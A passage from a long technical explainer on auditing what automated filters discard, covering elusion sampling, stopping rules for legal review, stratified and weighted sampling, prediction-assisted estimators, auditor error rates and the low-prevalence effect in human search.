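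Courts have also ordered elusion tests for ordinary keyword searches. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the other side "reasonably believes" that certain kinds of documents are missing. The plaintiffs would have had to guess what was in a pile they couldn't see. They asked for a random sample instead, and the judge agreed. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*, he rejected the argument that this would be too expensive and set the sample at 95% confidence with a margin of ±2%, or about 2,400 documents. In a later decision summarised by the law firm Sidley, a court-appointed special master in the same state described this margin as typical and put the usual sample at 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

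*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares this use of sampling to the sale of quack remedies. It suggests replacing "±2% at 95% confidence" with "a random sample of size 2,400", because the first phrase mainly serves to intimidate. For recall, according to the paper, the real margin is several times larger, so such a sample can expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. If the people labelling the sample know how the documents were coded before, there is no limit on the error.

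Recall figures often cover only the software, not the steps before and after it. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, the software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of what the software passes on, the whole process has a recall of 42%. An elusion test on the software's discards would miss most of the relevant documents lost. In any system where simple rules throw items out before the main model scores them, the auditor has to sample from everything that no human saw, including those early rejects.

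Grossman and Cormack go further and argue that recall is for comparing methods under controlled conditions, and that nobody can estimate it precisely in a single case. The sample sizes above mostly support this view. A one-sided guarantee is possible for a single pile, but it takes several times as many labels as litigants normally pay for.

Parties that produce documents in lawsuits tend to think the worry about missed documents is overblown. EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019), written from their perspective, argues that a review with 80% recall is very unlikely to miss any important facts, and that the discarded documents rarely contain anything significant. That is plausible for lawsuits, where several emails often record the same fact, so missing one does little harm. The argument is weaker for tumours or break-ins, where each miss can be a separate patient or attack.

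Courts haven't settled what result is good enough. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, find that federal courts have ruled on this too rarely to give litigants a standard. They cite a 2024 order in the passenger lawsuits against Uber that required disclosure of recall but didn't specify a percentage.

### Rules for when to stop reading

In many legal reviews, the discarded pile isn't fixed until the end. The software re-ranks the unread documents as lawyers work through the list, and the discards are whatever is left when they stop. Lawyers often read until the relevant documents seem to have run out, then sample the rest. If the sample contains no relevant documents, they stop. If it does, they feed the sample to the software as training data, keep reading, and test again later.

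Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that this doesn't provide the promised confidence because every new test is another chance to pass by luck. A pile like the one in the worked example, but with 978 misses, has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-item test. If the lawyers test ten times and the extra reading doesn't reduce the number of misses, the pile has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

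Stopping when an estimate of recall first reaches the target has the same flaw. Lewis and colleagues calculate the bias for a simple case in which every document is relevant and the target is 50%. The lawyers pick a random sample in advance and stop once they have come across half of it. With a sample of 10 documents from a large collection, they will have read only about 45% of the collection on average.

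Cormack and Grossman's Target rule uses a random sample of relevant documents to decide when a review can stop. Before the review starts, someone draws random documents until 10 relevant ones turn up, and hides the result from the review team. The review stops once the team has found all 10 on its own. If the team had found only a share t of all relevant documents, the chance that all 10 were among them would be about t^10, which is 5% when t is 74%. The rule therefore guarantees a recall of at least about 74% with 95% confidence. This is the same calculation as the zero-miss formula, applied to a sample of relevant documents instead of a sample of discards.

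Lewis and colleagues extend the idea to any sample size and any recall goal. To guarantee 80% recall with 95% confidence, a review team can stop after finding 14 out of 14 hidden documents, 21 out of 22, 45 out of 50, or 135 out of 158. The team fixes the stopping point before the review begins, so checking progress along the way doesn't weaken the guarantee.

A larger sample takes more work at the start but usually lets the team stop sooner. One test used a collection of news stories that were all already labeled, so the true recall could be computed at each stopping point. For one topic, the worst of 100 trial runs took 14 times as much work with 14 hidden documents as with 30. The last few relevant documents can be very far down the list, so a team that has to find all 14 may end up reading almost everything.

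When relevant documents are rare, finding them by random sampling takes a lot of reading. One topic made up 0.24% of the collection, so the random draw turned up about 410 irrelevant stories for each relevant one. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, finding that many means reading about 38,500 random ones. At the 0.2% in the worked example, it would mean reading about 192,500.

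Many teams therefore fall back on rules that need no random sample, such as stopping when recent batches contain few relevant documents. Teams that follow these rules judge the unread pile by documents the software selected. If the software ranks a whole category of relevant documents at the bottom, few relevant documents will seem to remain while that category is still unread.

Yang and colleagues instead estimate recall by adding up the model's scores for the read and unread documents. In their tests, the method hit a range of recall targets fairly accurately, though they concede that the scores are rarely exact probabilities.

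Medical researchers who screen thousands of abstracts for a systematic review, a study that tries to gather all the evidence on a question, must decide when to stop reading. Yang and colleagues describe a rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen for making this decision. The screeners follow the software's ranking until a rule of thumb suggests they are nearly done, then read random abstracts and use a hypergeometric test to check whether they have reached their recall target.

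### Do clustered errors spoil the sample?

Misses often come in clusters. A single phishing campaign can account for hundreds of them, because its messages share a template and a filter that misses one will probably miss the rest. The formulas above seem to assume that items are independent, so a reader might suspect that they give too much confidence.

Similarity among the misses doesn't change the chance that a random sample from a fixed pile will contain none of them. Each discard is already either a miss or not, so chance only affects which ones the auditor picks. The probability of a clean sample is C(N₀ − m, n) / C(N₀, n), where N₀ is the number of discards, m is the number of misses and n is the sample size. For example, a sample of 3,000 is exactly as likely to include at least one of 978 copies of the same email as at least one of 978 unrelated emails.

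The objection does apply if the auditor samples in clusters. To save effort, an auditor might pick one random day of the month and label 3,000 discards from that day. If all 978 misses came from a campaign on a single day, the auditor would have a 29 in 30 chance of picking a different day and finding none of them. The formula would still give the usual 95% confidence, which would be wrong.

Overall recall also doesn't show whether the misses are clustered in one group. If 100 of the 2,000 targets belong to a new type of attack and the filter misses all of them, overall recall can still be as high as 95%. A company that cares about a particular type of target, or a particular group of patients or applicants, needs a sample large enough to estimate recall for that group.

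Above all, clusters make it risky to project the result forward. A limit of 978 misses applies only to the pile that the auditor sampled. One new campaign could add 5,000 misses next month, and the auditor couldn't predict that from this month's labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's finite-pile results treat all items and labels as fixed. Their results for a continuing stream require the audited items to be random draws from the same population that the guarantee covers, and that population soon changes when attackers are trying new methods.

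A team can notice large outbreaks of misses much sooner by spreading its labelling out. Labelling 100 random discards a day takes about as many labels as labelling 3,000 once a month. If 5,000 misses arrive in a day with 33,000 discards, that day's sample of 100 should contain about 15 of them. The team would still fail to notice a steady 7 misses a day most of the time.

### Auditing again after a change

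An audit applies only to the filter that produced the pile. If the team moves the threshold, retrains the model or switches to a vendor's new version, the filter discards a different set of items, and the old result no longer covers them.

Testing a patched filter on the old audit sample saves the cost of new labels, but the result can be misleading. Suppose a filter has 600 misses and an audit with 14,680 labels finds 9 of them. The team patches the filter until it surfaces all 9, then runs it on the same sample again. The sample now shows no misses, which would normally rule out 200 or more. But the patch may have fixed only those 9 items and left the other 591 misses in place.

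Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the team to fix the filter and the audit rule before anyone looks at the labels. Even learning that a filter failed counts as looking, since the team will change the filter's design in response. The team can still use labels from a failed audit as training data, but the next guarantee needs a fresh sample or a method designed from the start for several rounds.

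Planning for several rounds takes fewer extra labels than one might expect. The simplest method is to divide the tolerated chance of error among the rounds. To certify ten filters at once with 95% overall confidence, an auditor allows each a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the clean sample needed to rule out a 1% elusion rate from 299 labels to 528 per filter. By the same method, a company that wants to be 95% sure that all twelve monthly audits in a year are right would need about 26,850 clean labels a month, instead of 14,680, to rule out 200 misses each time.

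A team that is choosing between thresholds can avoid this increase. It fixes the list of thresholds and the maximum number of misses in advance, then tests the thresholds in order, starting with the most lenient, which surfaces the most items. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the full 5% chance of error. Misses never decrease as the threshold gets stricter, so the team can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

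### Keeping the selection unpredictable

All these guarantees assume that a miss is as likely to enter the sample as any other discard. That assumption fails if someone who can influence the items or the filter's decisions knows which items the auditor will check.

If the auditor takes every 327th discard, a vendor could send just those items to a better and more expensive model, and the audit would measure that model instead of the usual one. An attacker who learned that audits happen in the first week of each month could wait for the second. Even staff acting in good faith may skew the results by rechecking closed alerts they know are up for review.

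The safest order is to let the filter finish, lock the list of discards, and only then draw the sample, using random numbers that nobody could have known beforehand. The organisation also has to keep the discards long enough for someone to label them.

Reviewers then have to label every item in the sample. An item they skip because it is long, damaged or confusing may be more likely than average to be a miss, since the same problem may have caused the filter to misclassify it. Relativity therefore counts every skipped document in an elusion sample as relevant. This rule is harsh when a sample contains few misses. In the worked example, one skipped item among 3,000 would raise the limit from 978 misses to about 1,549.

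## Sampling likely misses more heavily

In the worked example, a uniform sample of 3,000 discards contains only 0.6 misses on average, so almost every label goes to an item the filter was right to discard. Items that scored just below the threshold are usually more likely to be misses than items that scored near zero, so an auditor can label more of the items near the threshold and correct for the imbalance afterwards.

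### Splitting the pile by score

Stratified sampling divides the discards into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose the 20,000 discards just below the threshold contain 150 of the 200 misses, and the other 960,000 contain 50. The auditor doesn't know these numbers, but assuming them lets us compare designs.

The auditor scales up each stratum separately. If stratum h has N_h items and n_h labels turn up k_h misses, then

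estimated misses = Σ N_h × k_h / n_h

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is roughly

√( Σ N_h² × e_h × (1 − e_h) / n_h )

where e_h is the elusion rate in stratum h. This is how three ways of spending 3,000 labels compare:

| Design | Labels just below the threshold | Labels in the rest | Standard error (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | about 61 | about 2,939 | 256 |
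| Most labels near the threshold | 2,000 | 1,000 | 222 |
| Optimal split | about 600 | about 2,400 | 158 |

The second design finds about 15 misses, compared with 0.6 for the uniform sample, but its standard error is only 13% lower. It estimates the 150 misses near the threshold very well, but most of the uncertainty comes from the other 50, which are scattered among 960,000 items. Only 1,000 of those items are labeled, so each miss found among them adds 960 to the estimated total.

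The optimal split follows a rule called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

n_h = n × N_h σ_h / Σ N_k σ_k, with σ_h = √(e_h × (1 − e_h))

A stratum gets more labels if it is bigger or if its labels vary more. Here N_h σ_h is about 1,726 near the threshold and 6,928 in the rest of the pile, so the stratum near the threshold gets 20% of the labels although it holds 2% of the pile. A uniform sample would need about 7,850 labels to estimate the misses as precisely.

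A standard error of 158 is still large when the true number is 200, and the estimate from a single audit is usually too low and occasionally far too high. In 88% of such audits, the low-score stratum yields no misses and the estimate averages about 150. In most of the others, it yields one, which adds 400 to the estimate.

Neyman's rule also requires each stratum's elusion rate, which is what the audit is meant to estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call the rule generally infeasible for this reason and allocate labels in proportion to stratum size. In the worked example, proportional allocation would barely help, lowering the standard error only from 256 to 255.

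Another option, used in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024), is to label a few items in every stratum as a pilot, estimate each σ_h from those, and then allocate the remaining labels. When misses are rare, a pilot will often find none in a stratum, and the formula would then assign that stratum no more labels. To prevent this, the paper adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary non-miss to each stratum's pilot. With a pilot of 200 labels per stratum in the worked example, this rule would typically assign all the remaining labels to the low-score stratum, giving a standard error of about 179.

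### Weighting each item by its chance of selection

An auditor can also do without strata and give every item its own chance of selection. If π_i is the probability that item i enters the sample, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator counts each miss found as 1/π_i misses:

estimated misses = Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the sampled items

where y_i is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50. The weighting removes the bias because each miss in the pile adds 1/π_i with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, which averages to exactly one. The Begg–Greenes correction does the same thing with just two probabilities, one for surfaced items and one for discards.

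The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is a version for designs that can draw the same item more than once. If each of n draws picks item i with probability p_i, then

estimated misses = (1/n) × Σ y_i / p_i

Neither estimator needs accurate scores. Bad scores make the estimate noisier, but they don't bias it as long as every item has a nonzero chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance.

Under Neyman's rule, an item's chance of being sampled is roughly proportional to the square root of its risk of being a miss. Near-threshold discards in the worked example are 144 times as likely to be misses as the rest, so the optimal split samples them 12 times as heavily. Sampling in direct proportion to risk would put 2,250 labels near the threshold and 750 in the rest, and the standard error would be 256, the same as for a uniform sample. Proportional and uniform sampling always give the same standard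 error when the risk scores are perfectly accurate.

Since real scores are rarely accurate probabilities, auditors usually tune the exponent. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, report settings between 0.25 and 1, and combine this weighting with strata. They tested it on a proprietary dataset of 342,035 items, of which the model had misclassified 0.44%. With 500 labels, strata alone were as precise as a random sample 2.6 times as large. The figure was 4.2 times for weighting alone and 6.3 times for the combination. With 2,500 labels, weighting alone did slightly better than the combination, but on a small breast cancer dataset it did slightly worse than random sampling.

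### Misses that the filter is sure about

These gains depend on the scores correctly predicting where the misses are. A confident error is a miss that the filter scored near zero, such as a phishing email built on a template unlike anything in the training data. Heavier sampling near the threshold leaves fewer labels for these items.

Suppose an auditor uses the 2,000/1,000 split and all 1,000 labels in the low-score stratum are clean. By the exact bound for a clean sample, up to about 2,870 misses could remain in that stratum, so recall could be as low as 39%. By comparison, if a uniform sample of 3,000 is clean, at most 978 misses could remain in the whole pile. Even with the optimal split, if all 2,400 labels in the low-score stratum are clean, up to about 1,200 misses could remain there.

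The audit's error estimate doesn't reflect the risk of overlooking misses in the low-score stratum. If the auditor finds 15 misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, the standard formula assigns that stratum no misses and no sampling error, giving an estimate of 150 misses with a 95% interval of about 74 to 226. But if the stratum held 2,000 misses, there would still be a 12% chance that the 1,000 labels there included none of them, and the auditor could report the same interval.

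*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in real card-fraud data. The test set had 142,404 transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, and the starting model gave 39 of the frauds a fraud probability below 1%. The researchers tested three sampling methods that favour transactions the model is unsure about, running each 1,000 times and labelling 2.5% of the transactions each time. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 65%, 82% and 63% of runs, compared with 92% for uniform sampling.

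Wu and colleagues suspect that the rarity of fraud was the main cause and that the confident errors made the problem worse. A sample that includes none of the 39 underestimates both the amount of fraud and its own margin of error. They left this dataset out of their efficiency comparisons because a narrow interval is worthless if it misses the true value.

### A minimum sampling rate everywhere

The usual remedy is to guarantee every discard some minimum chance of selection. One way is to draw part of the sample uniformly from the whole pile and the rest from likely misses. The weight of any single find is then at most 1 divided by the minimum chance.

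If the auditor in the worked example draws 1,500 labels uniformly and 1,500 from just below the threshold, the standard error is about 186. About 1,469 of the labels are from the low-score stratum. If none of those is a miss, the stratum contains at most about 1,960 misses. This design is more precise than a uniform sample but gives a weaker guarantee about the number of misses.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mix of uniform and targeted sampling. They estimate how large the model's errors are for different kinds of item, then pick the share of uniform sampling that would minimise the variance. Because those estimates may be wrong, they can also pick the share that does best under the worst plausible mistake. They prove that, with large samples and good error estimates, the mixed design is at least as precise as both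 a uniform sample and the original targeted one.

The best share of uniform sampling can be large. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the median best share was 75% when the rest of the sampling was based on model uncertainty.

But a minimum rate doesn't make the usual intervals trustworthy. All three methods that failed on the fraud data already included a 50% uniform component. That guaranteed each of the 39 confident errors only about a 1.25% chance of selection, and at that rate 61% of samples would contain none of them. An auditor can deal with this by reporting both the weighted estimate, which uses every label, and an exact upper limit computed from the uniform component alone.

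### A test of moderation recall on Reddit

Wei and colleagues designed their method for the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation. They argue that accuracy should mean precision and recall, and recall requires an estimate of how many violating posts were left up.

They first tried the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites that people had already labelled for toxicity. They built a filter from ten keywords to stand in for a moderation system. It classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones, and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic. They wanted to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence, which takes about 2,250 labels with random sampling.

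Wei and colleagues used a language model fine-tuned to spot toxic comments to score everything the filter had left up, then divided the comments into bins by score. This method needed as few as half the labels of random sampling with the best settings, but saved no labels with the worst. Bins with equal numbers of comments worked better than bins covering equal ranges of scores. Using too many bins wasted labels because each bin needed its own pilot sample.

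They then estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit communities in December 2022, using 400 labels per community, 50 from each of eight bins. Records of removed comments were incomplete, so they assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack. This makes the recall figures upper limits. The removals also include those by human moderators.

| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Recall at most | Labels needed, stratified | Labels needed, random |
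|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 10% | 1,033 | 1,401 |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 13% | 1,425 | 2,142 |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 15% | 2,078 | 2,455 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 18% | 1,488 | 2,567 |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 41% | 2,477 | 3,556 |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 84% | 5,027 | 7,591 |

The last two columns show how many labels are needed to estimate the rate of attacks to within a fifth of its value. Stratifying reduces that number by 15% to 42%, even though the scoring model was trained on data from a different community.

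The paper's margins of error look far too small. In r/legaladvice, the annotators found 6 attacks in 400 comments, a rate of 1.50%, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. Even in the most favourable case, with all six attacks in the same bin, the standard formula would give a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way. That would put the upper limit on recall between about 75% and 95%, whereas the paper reports 81% to 86%. The conclusion that moderators in r/politics leave most personal attacks up is safe because the gap there is so large.

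The method is also less practical when misses are rarer. Estimating the worked example's elusion rate of 0.02% to within a fifth of its value would require labeling about 318,000 randomly chosen items. Even halving that number would leave about 159,000 to label.

### Pinterest's daily sample of views

Pinterest cuts the cost of labelling by having a language model do most of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. It measures the share of views that go to violating content, so a post seen 10,000 times counts 10,000 times as much as one seen once. This is close to an elusion rate weighted by views, although it also counts views of posts that moderators later removed.

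Each post first gets a weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is its number of views that day and s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, posts enter the sample in proportion to their views. With both at 1, they enter in proportion to views times risk. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero, and new posts without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median, so that they can still enter the sample.

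To draw m posts in one pass, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, computes −log(U)/w, and keeps the m posts with the lowest results. A high weight makes a low result likelier. A language model then labels each sampled post according to the written policy, and people recheck a random portion of its labels. Finally, a Hansen–Hurwitz ratio gives the share of views that went to violating posts:

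prevalence = Σ (C_i × y_i / p_i) / Σ (C_i / p_i)

Pinterest labels about 10,000 posts a day in one policy area, 50,000 in another and 100,000 in a third. It can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level by comparing weekly averages. The same sample provides estimates by country, age of post and part of the app. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes using the daily labels to calibrate cheaper estimates for about 100 product experiments at a time.

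When the team changes the scoring model, it draws samples with the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree. This tests the weighting well, because changing the scores should affect only the margin of error. Dobi and colleagues also report that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports the doubts about using complaints to count misses.

Samples using risk scores contain 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples based on views alone, which is the main evidence that risk scores make sampling more efficient. But the precision of the estimate can improve by much less. In the worked example, the 2,000/1,000 split finds about 25 times as many misses as a uniform sample but lowers the standard error by only 13%.

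Dobi and colleagues show narrower intervals in a simulation of 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating. But the violating posts score 0.8 on average and the harmless ones 0.2, and a violating post has about a 3 in a million chance of scoring below 0.1. The simulation therefore contains practically no confident errors, and its ε of one millionth would be far too small to protect against them. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't work out its recall.

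### Adding predictions for every item

Predictions can also enter the calculation itself. Prediction-powered inference adds up the predicted probabilities of all the discards, then uses a small random labelled sample to correct the total:

estimated misses = Σ f_i over all discards + Σ (y_i − f_i) / π_i over the sampled ones

Here f_i is the predicted probability that item i is a miss. If the sampled items contain more misses than predicted, the second sum raises the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, however bad the predictions are, as long as no item's own label was used to make its prediction.

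*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) extends this to samples that favour items for which the model's predictions are uncertain. Statisticians call the general formula augmented inverse probability weighting. They also call it "doubly robust" because it works if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. An auditor sets the selection probabilities and so knows they are correct.

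Bad predictions can still make the estimate noisier than one based on the labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives a version of the estimate that multiplies every prediction by a number λ, where λ = 0 ignores the predictions. With a suitable λ, this version is at least as precise as the estimate from the labels alone.

How much the predictions help depends on how close f_i is to y_i for individual items. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels in some of their experiments with data from opinion polls, a census and protein research. When misses are rare, the gain can be tiny. Suppose a model predicts exactly the right rates in the worked example, 0.75% near the threshold and 0.005% elsewhere. Its prediction for every actual miss is still off by more than 0.99, and the standard error of a uniform sample of 3,000 falls only from 256 to 255.

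A model that identified 150 of the 200 misses with no false alarms would halve the standard error to 128. The filter's own scores can't separate the misses this well, because the filter would have surfaced any item it could identify so clearly. The auditor would need a model that is better than the filter or makes different errors.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) simulates the method on records of AI agents at work. A language model judges whether an agent completed each task, and its error rates depend on the length of the record, the kind of task and the number of tools the agent used. These factors combine into 48 types of episode.

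One way to correct the judge's verdicts is to measure its error rates on a separate labelled set. With 600 labels, the estimated success rate was off by an average of 18.8 percentage points, because most types of episode had too few labels. With 4,800 labels, it was still off by 7.7 points. The average error was 1.8 to 2.0 points when people labelled a random 12% of the agent's own episodes and the estimator combined those labels with predictions for all the agent's episodes.

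The paper doesn't report how many episodes the 12% came from, so we can't treat this as a comparison at equal effort. An error of 2 percentage points, which is acceptable for a success rate, is also far too large for an elusion rate of 0.02%. The lesson for filters is that labels from a random sample of the items in question can correct a model's errors even when labels from elsewhere can't.

Ameur and colleagues also tested the effect of watching results as labels come in. They simulated 200 audits and checked each one after every episode, up to 3,000 episodes. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of audits. A method designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. This method requires every episode to have a minimum chance of selection, because otherwise a single label could carry unlimited weight.

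## Errors made by the auditors

The calculations so far assume that every audit label is correct. But auditors overlook some misses and wrongly flag some junk. When misses are rare, the junk they flag can outnumber the misses.

Suppose auditors recognise 80% of target items and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest. If they labelled all 980,000 discards in the worked example, they would flag 160 of the 200 misses and about 980 harmless items. They would report an elusion rate of about 0.116%, which implies about 1,140 misses instead of 200 and a recall of 61% instead of 90%.

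The same auditors would distort the estimate much less if misses were common. If 20% of the discards were misses, they would report 16.1%, and nearly all of the error would come from targets they overlooked.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the auditors' error rates are known, simple algebra removes their effect. Let e be the true elusion rate, s the auditors' sensitivity (the share of misses they recognise) and f their false-alarm rate. They flag a share s of the misses and a share f of everything else, so they report

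p = s × e + f × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.001163 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) = 0.000204, which corresponds to the correct count of 200 misses.

The trouble is that p and f are almost equal, so a small error in f makes a big difference to what is left after the subtraction. This is what happens if the team uses a slightly wrong false-alarm rate:

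| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,425 | 56% |
| 0.05% | 813 | 69% |
| 0.09% | 323 | 85% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 200 | 90% |
| 0.11% | 77 | 96% |
| 0.12% | −45 | impossible |

An error in the sensitivity matters far less than an error in the false-alarm rate. Assuming a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80% gives an estimate of 229 misses. But to measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditors would have to label about 384,000 items already known to be harmless.

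Even when the auditors' error rates are known exactly, correcting for them gives a very noisy estimate in a small audit. In a random sample of 3,000 discards, these auditors flag about 3.5 items on average, of which 3 are false alarms. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 763 misses, compared with 256 for perfect labels, and about a third of such audits would give a negative estimate.

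Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012) ran into the same problem with fake hotel reviews in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*. In tests, their classifier caught about 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 11% of genuine reviews. The correction then gives a negative prevalence for any site where the classifier flags fewer than about 11% of reviews, so they also used a Bayesian version, which treats the prevalence and both error rates as uncertain and always returns a rate between 0 and 1. But when misses are as rare as in the worked example, its estimate would probably depend heavily on the auditor's prior assumptions. Ott and colleagues could not check their absolute estimates, so they concentrated on differences between sites.

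The correction fails completely when a detector flags nothing, because p is then 0 and the formula returns zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a real case in which an automated quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations with an ordering chatbot, although human review had confirmed 23 defects.

### A second look at every apparent miss

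The practical fix is to have a more careful reviewer recheck every item the auditors flag. In a sample of 3,000 that means three or four items, few enough for an expert to spend an afternoon on them. If the expert rejects all the false alarms, f drops to zero and the correction becomes e = p / s. The standard error then falls from 763 misses to about 286.

The expert has to check the flagged items carefully in the second review. If the expert wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, an audit of the whole discard pile would confirm 98 false alarms along with 160 real misses, and the corrected estimate would be about 322 misses.

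The second review can't correct the 40 misses that the first auditor cleared, because nobody rechecks cleared items, just as nobody checks the filter's discards when there is no audit.

This matters most when the auditors find no misses in the sample. If their sensitivity is s, the probability that they find none in n random discards is at most (1 − s × e)^n. The usual limit therefore applies to s × e, and the team has to divide it by s to get a limit on e. With a sensitivity of 80%, the limit after 3,000 clean labels rises from 978 misses to about 1,220, and guaranteed recall falls from 65% to 60%. Lowering the limit to 978 again would take 3,750 clean labels.

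That assumes the team knows the auditors' sensitivity. If the auditors recognised 40 of 50 known targets in a test, their true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 66%. If the team splits its 5% chance of error between this test and the audit, the upper limit on misses rises to about 1,820 and guaranteed recall drops to about 50%.

A more expensive option is to have two people label every item and to follow up on any item that either one flags. If their errors were independent, two auditors with 80% sensitivity would catch 96% of misses. Breast cancer screening programmes use a version of this, and the gains are smaller than independence predicts. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a study of 28,636 women, reports sensitivity of 94.8% with two readers and 87.8% with one. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a second reader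 raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to only 68.6%, whereas independent errors would have given about 87%. Presumably some of those cancers were hard for any reader to see.

### The low-prevalence effect

Someone reading through thousands of discards may not reach 80% sensitivity. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect.

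Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans, and varied how often a target was present. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among photographs of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half the participants could also press a key to reverse their previous answer.

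In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread them over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study.

The table shows the share of targets that people missed. The three rates for Wolfe's experiment come from *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

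| Experiment | Target in 50% of images | In 10% | In 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% | not tested | 30% |

Of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the later session. The settings differed in more than cancer prevalence, but the radiologists probably didn't try less hard in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

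Misses in a discarded pile can be much rarer than 1%. In the worked example, they make up 0.02% of the discards. The closest evidence on how well people spot such rare targets comes from millions of rounds of Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for banned items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

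Still, I-can't-see-it errors like these may not carry over to audits in full.

 

Some studies find no effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, possibly because its task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff's results show that being able to correct answers also matters. They concluded that people often notice the target but have already pressed the "absent" key. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) report that corrections didn't help in later experiments with harder searches.

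*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review, combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people become much more reluctant to answer "present", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets doesn't reliably change. The reluctance was greater in experiments where people learned after each answer whether they were right. Auditors rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. The reluctance was also greatest in small studies, which may be a sign of publication bias.

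In some tasks without feedback, people show the opposite tendency. When they sort items one at a time and one category becomes rare, they start including borderline items in it. Deciding whether a post counts as harassment may be closer to this kind of task than to a baggage search, so auditors could raise more false alarms. A team therefore can't use the miss rates from these experiments and has to measure its own auditors.

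### Getting auditors to find more

Many obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. The cause named in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) would explain why slowing people down doesn't help.

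Mixing in known positives works better. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target. Ten short bursts interrupted the search. In these bursts, half of the images contained a target, and people learned whether they were right. They did not miss a larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms.

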